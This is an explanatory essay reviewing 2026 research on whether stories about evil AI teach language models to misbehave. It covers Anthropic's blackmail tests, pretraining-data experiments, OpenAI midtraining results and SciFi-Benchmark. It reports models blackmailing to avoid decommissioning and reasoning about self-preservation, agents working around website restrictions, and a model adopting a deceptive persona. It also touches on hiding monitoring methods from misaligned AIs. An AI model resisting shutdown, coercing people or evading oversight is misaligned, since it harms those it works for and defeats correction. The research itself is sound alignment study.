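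The researchers also trained a model on new stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act. The model had only been pretrained, and the stories came to 14 million tokens (words or parts of words). They then trained it on ordinary chats and compared it with a model trained without the stories. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less, even though the stories weren't about blackmail or the other situations in the tests.

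A larger set of stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Some of the improvement came from about 12,000 stories in which characters set healthy boundaries, handle self-criticism and stay calm in difficult conversations. Adding these to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would have worked.

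Other kinds of training text also reduced misbehaviour, some more efficiently than stories. The researchers tried transcripts of an assistant refusing to misbehave in situations much like the tests. About 30 million tokens of these lowered the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests from 22% to only 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. The most efficient text was a set of conversations, totalling 3 million tokens, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice.

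A remedy without any fictional AIs worked at least as well as the stories, which is a reason not to infer the cause of the bad behaviour from what fixed it. Aspirin relieves headaches that weren't caused by a lack of aspirin. Similarly, good stories about AI could improve Claude's behaviour even if bad ones had never harmed it.

### From "most likely" to "responsible"

Kutasov and colleagues wrote that the model "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction. They didn't test this by training a new model on pretraining text without the fiction, which would have been far more expensive than training an existing model on additional stories.

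Anthropic's announcement on X was more confident about the cause and vaguer about the text. Anthropic wrote that it believed the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", which could include news stories, forum arguments and safety research as well as novels. Journalists then presented this belief about internet text as a fact about stories in headlines such as Leistner's *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026). The Next Web was more careful in the article itself, where it called the explanation plausible, doubted whether it was complete, and pointed out that 96% was not a real-world rate.

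Claude could have learned to blackmail even if it had never read anything about AI. The scenario has the plot of an office thriller, and people in thrillers and in the news often threaten to expose each other's affairs.

A science fiction writer who commented on Transformer's article offered a different explanation, that AIs misbehave in both fiction and reality because resisting shutdown helps with almost any goal. The transcripts partly support this. In one that Kutasov and colleagues published, the model reasons that decommissioning would end its ability to serve American interests. But the model could also have learned that argument from a story, so the transcript doesn't show which explanation is right.

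Another result doesn't fit well with role-play. When Anthropic asked Claude to assess, before acting, whether it was in a test, Claude misbehaved more often when it said the situation was real. We might expect the opposite from a model that was only playing a part, though a model can presumably continue a dramatic story without classifying it as fiction.

Some of the press reaction was about who was to blame. Futurism's *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason* asked why the company couldn't take responsibility for its product instead of blaming "the sum output of humankind". The Indian Express' *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats* presented the finding as a problem with "AI doomerism". *‘Maybe me too’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that Elon Musk had asked on X whether it was the fault of "Yud" (Eliezer Yudkowsky) and added, "Maybe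 me too". Yudkowsky had warned people in 2007 against reasoning from fictional evidence, which is similar to what Anthropic's model was doing if the company is right.

The Next Web also reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had scored zero on the blackmail tests. That score means little for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, because Anthropic had trained both on very similar scenarios, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in less familiar situations far more often than Opus 4.5. The zero for Opus 4.5 is better evidence, since Anthropic didn't train it on such scenarios. Claude agents still worked around restrictions on real websites in 2026, so the wider problem remained despite better scores on blackmail.

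### Changing the pretraining text

The most direct test of the hypothesis is to pretrain several models that differ only in their training text about AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with models of 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which are tiny compared with the models of leading companies.

The researchers trained one model on 500 billion tokens of ordinary web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality material. For a second model, they removed most discussion of AI, including passages about villains such as HAL 9000, using a filter that flagged about 9% of the web text. They trained two more models on the ordinary text plus millions of AI-written documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's documents showed AIs misbehaving when a lot was at stake, and the other's showed AIs behaving well. The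 documents were written as news articles, research papers, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and film plots.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it thousands of situations based on writing about AI safety, each with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one situation, drawn from *AI 2027*, an AI designing its successor must choose whether to secretly make the successor loyal to the AI's own values. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action, before and after identical post-training. The fourth row shows a variant in which the bad examples appeared only in a short final stage of pretraining.

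| What the model read about AI | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 35% |
| Almost nothing | 31% | 31% |
| Ordinary text plus bad examples throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Ordinary text plus bad examples at the end | 74% | 46% |
| Ordinary text plus good examples throughout | 9% | 13% |

Removing text about AI lowered the misaligned share by 14 points, which is evidence for the hypothesis. But the filter removed news and safety research along with fiction, so the result doesn't show how much science fiction contributed.

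The size of the drop is also uncertain. A model guessing at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so the 45% for ordinary text is close to chance. The model trained on ordinary text also favoured whichever answer came first more strongly than the other models did. Tice and colleagues asked every question in both orders and averaged the results, so this bias would push its score towards 50%.

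If the model picked the first answer 60% of the time, position alone would determine about a fifth of its answers, and a true rate of 31% would look like 35%. That bias would explain only part of the gap. Still, the researchers could afford only one run of each kind, so they couldn't measure how much the results would vary by chance.

The good examples had a much larger effect, and it is harder to attribute to overlap between the training documents and the test. The added documents described the same situations as the questions in the table, with nearly 3,000 documents per question, so these models had trained on something close to the test itself. Tice and colleagues therefore held out 1,503 questions that no document covered. On those questions, before post-training, good examples cut the misaligned share from 40% to 6%, while bad examples left it at 40%.

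After post-training, the model that had read bad examples throughout its earlier training did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that a model with a clear idea of bad behaviour is easier to train out of it. But bad examples at the end of that earlier training did lasting harm, so the order in which a model reads its text may matter as much as the amount.

Tice and colleagues also tried thousands of long stories, including classics such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to give the hero a steadfast AI companion. These worked much less well than the documents about specific dilemmas. Most of a novel is about scenery, plot and other characters, and a story about a kind companion on a raft has little to do with whether an AI should deceive its developers.

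Kutasov and colleagues got better results from stories, perhaps because their models were more capable or because their stories explained the characters' reasons. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) also found that documents can affect what a model learns from later training. Two models with identical later training could adopt different values if they had first been trained on different documents about how they were meant to behave.

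### A failure to carry over

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), OpenAI researchers tested some of the same documents on a more capable model, similar in size to the company's o4-mini reasoning model. They trained one version on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another on as many about misbehaving AIs, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics and programming, without any safety training.

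On the multiple-choice questions from the earlier study, the three versions ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller than in that study. In more realistic chats, the version trained on documents about good AIs and the one trained on documents about misbehaving AIs both behaved as well as or better than the version trained on neither. In tests where the model acted as an agent, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly. On one test of concern for people's long-term well-being, the version trained on documents about misbehaving AIs did better than the one trained on documents about good AIs.

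OpenAI's researchers had no good explanation, but they suggested that training on text about misalignment of any kind makes the subject more prominent in the model, which may help it learn good behaviour later. If so, a story about an evil AI could be beneficial as long as later training is sound.

The negative result has limits too. The roughly 340 million tokens of documents may have been too few, and the researchers added them after pretraining instead of throughout it. They also tested only one kind of document, while Anthropic's more successful mixture included explanations of its constitution. But OpenAI's model was closer to a commercial product than the small models Tice and colleagues trained, and its tests were closer to real use. The results are a good reason to doubt that a large effect on a model's questionnaire answers means a large effect on its behavior as an agent with access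 to email.

### Rules drawn from fiction

Developers can also draw test questions and rules from science fiction. Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025), in *SciFi-Benchmark*, asked a Google model to recall moments in 824 works when an AI or robot made an important decision. The works included films, novels, television series and 95 scientific books. The model used these moments to produce 9,056 questions with 53,384 possible answers, and more than 13,000 rules that would have prevented the bad decisions.

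Three people checked only a small part of this, rating 264 answers to 51 questions. The main results use the 189 answers on which all three agreed. The machines' original decisions matched the raters' judgement 21.2% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro's judgements of whether each answer was desirable matched the raters' 79.4% of the time, and up to 95.8% when it was given a written set of rules, which the researchers call a constitution.

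The 21.2% figure is weak evidence about science fiction in general. The 51 questions come from six works, including *The Terminator*, *2001* and *R.U.R.*, and one of the six, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, is nonfiction. Osawa and colleagues found that most of the AIs in their much broader sample were friendly.

Rules that did not come from a long study of fiction also scored well. Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, after one amendment by Gemini, reached the top score of 95.8%. The Hippocratic Oath reached 93.7%, and the single instruction "Do what is best for humanity" reached 91.0%. Some of the gain may also come from the wording of the question. With rules, the question was whether an answer broke them, which is easier to determine than whether the answer was desirable.

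Long lists of rules from fiction helped most when the researchers told the model to swap good and bad. With that instruction, agreement fell to 23.3% without rules but reached 92.3% with a list of 128 rules that Gemini had amended ten times. That list is more than 300,000 characters long, about the length of a short novel.

Stories written for dramatic conflict can also produce bad rules. The model used *R.U.R.* to derive a rule against starting violence "unless in immediate self-defense". Čapek's robots could have used that exception to justify their revolt, and a later round of amendments removed it.

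Sermanet and colleagues also had a model label the reasons for bad decisions across 783 works. The most common reason was misinterpreted instructions, at 14.8%, while self-preservation accounted for only 5.1%. The model labeled the works from memory and got Skynet's motive wrong. But if the labels are roughly right, an AI that fights for its own survival is a less typical villain than Anthropic's announcement implies.

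Bostrom imagined a superintelligent machine that turns everything, including people, into paperclips because its instructions were careless. Because Gemini rejected this plan, Sermanet and colleagues draw the bolder conclusion that an AI intelligent enough to be powerful would probably have enough common sense not to follow it. The blackmail tests are strong evidence against this, since the models in them recognised that blackmail was unethical and did it anyway. Gemini's answers show that a model can tell which action people would approve of, but not that it would choose that action under pressure.

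### Who should do something about it

If stories about bad AIs do make models worse, one response is to ask people to write fewer of them. The AI Futures Project has an interest in this question because one ending of its *AI 2027* features AIs that kill almost everyone. Its *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that one more scenario is "a drop in the ocean" and that its effect on models is much smaller than the benefit of getting people to think about the future. If experiments prove this wrong, the group says, developers should clean their training data, because nobody could get the whole world to stop talking about alignment.

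The numbers mostly support the group. Tice and colleagues added about 5 billion tokens of bad examples during the main stage of pretraining. A 100,000-word novel is about 130,000 tokens, so matching that would take about 38,000 novels. Even this amount had no effect on the questions that the documents didn't cover. That many novels would be an even smaller share of a leading company's training text.

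But a few documents can have an outsized effect on a model if they describe that model. According to Transformer, Anthropic found that an early version of Claude 4 sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's research, probably because it had been trained on transcripts Anthropic had published. The company needed extra measures to remove the behaviour. This is a clearer case of self-fulfilling text than the blackmail, although the text came from a safety study rather than science fiction.

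Even that case is a weak argument against writing about AI misbehavior. Anthropic found the blackmail by looking for it and published the results, which let other companies check their own models. If researchers had not published, in order to protect future training data, developers would have had less reason to fix the gap in safety training that Kutasov and colleagues blame for the blackmail. Novelists have even less reason to stop, since their best-known AI villains are already in the training data.

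Developers choose what their models are trained on and in what order. They can filter out stories about evil AIs, label them as bad examples or add better ones. Filtering out all such stories may be unwise, because Tice and colleagues got far better results from adding good examples, many of which show an AI considering a bad action and rejecting it. Adding them lowered the models' scores on ordinary tests of ability by two to four percentage points. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, argues for a narrower filter that removes descriptions of how companies monitor their models, so that a misaligned AI would have to work out for itself how to escape detection and might make mistakes.

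Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who has done much to draw attention to the problem, told Transformer that it was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thinks the mechanism is probably real. That was a fair summary. The 2026 experiments have strengthened the evidence that the mechanism exists more than the evidence that it drives the behaviour of leading models.

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites Evan Hubinger's worry that this effect may become far worse once models start to classify themselves as superhuman AIs, because text about such machines seems much darker than text about ordinary assistants. Stories about superintelligence would then matter most when a model first had reason to think they were about it. Researchers could look for early signs by repeating the experiment with Claude's name and telling the model that the AI in the scenario is superintelligent.
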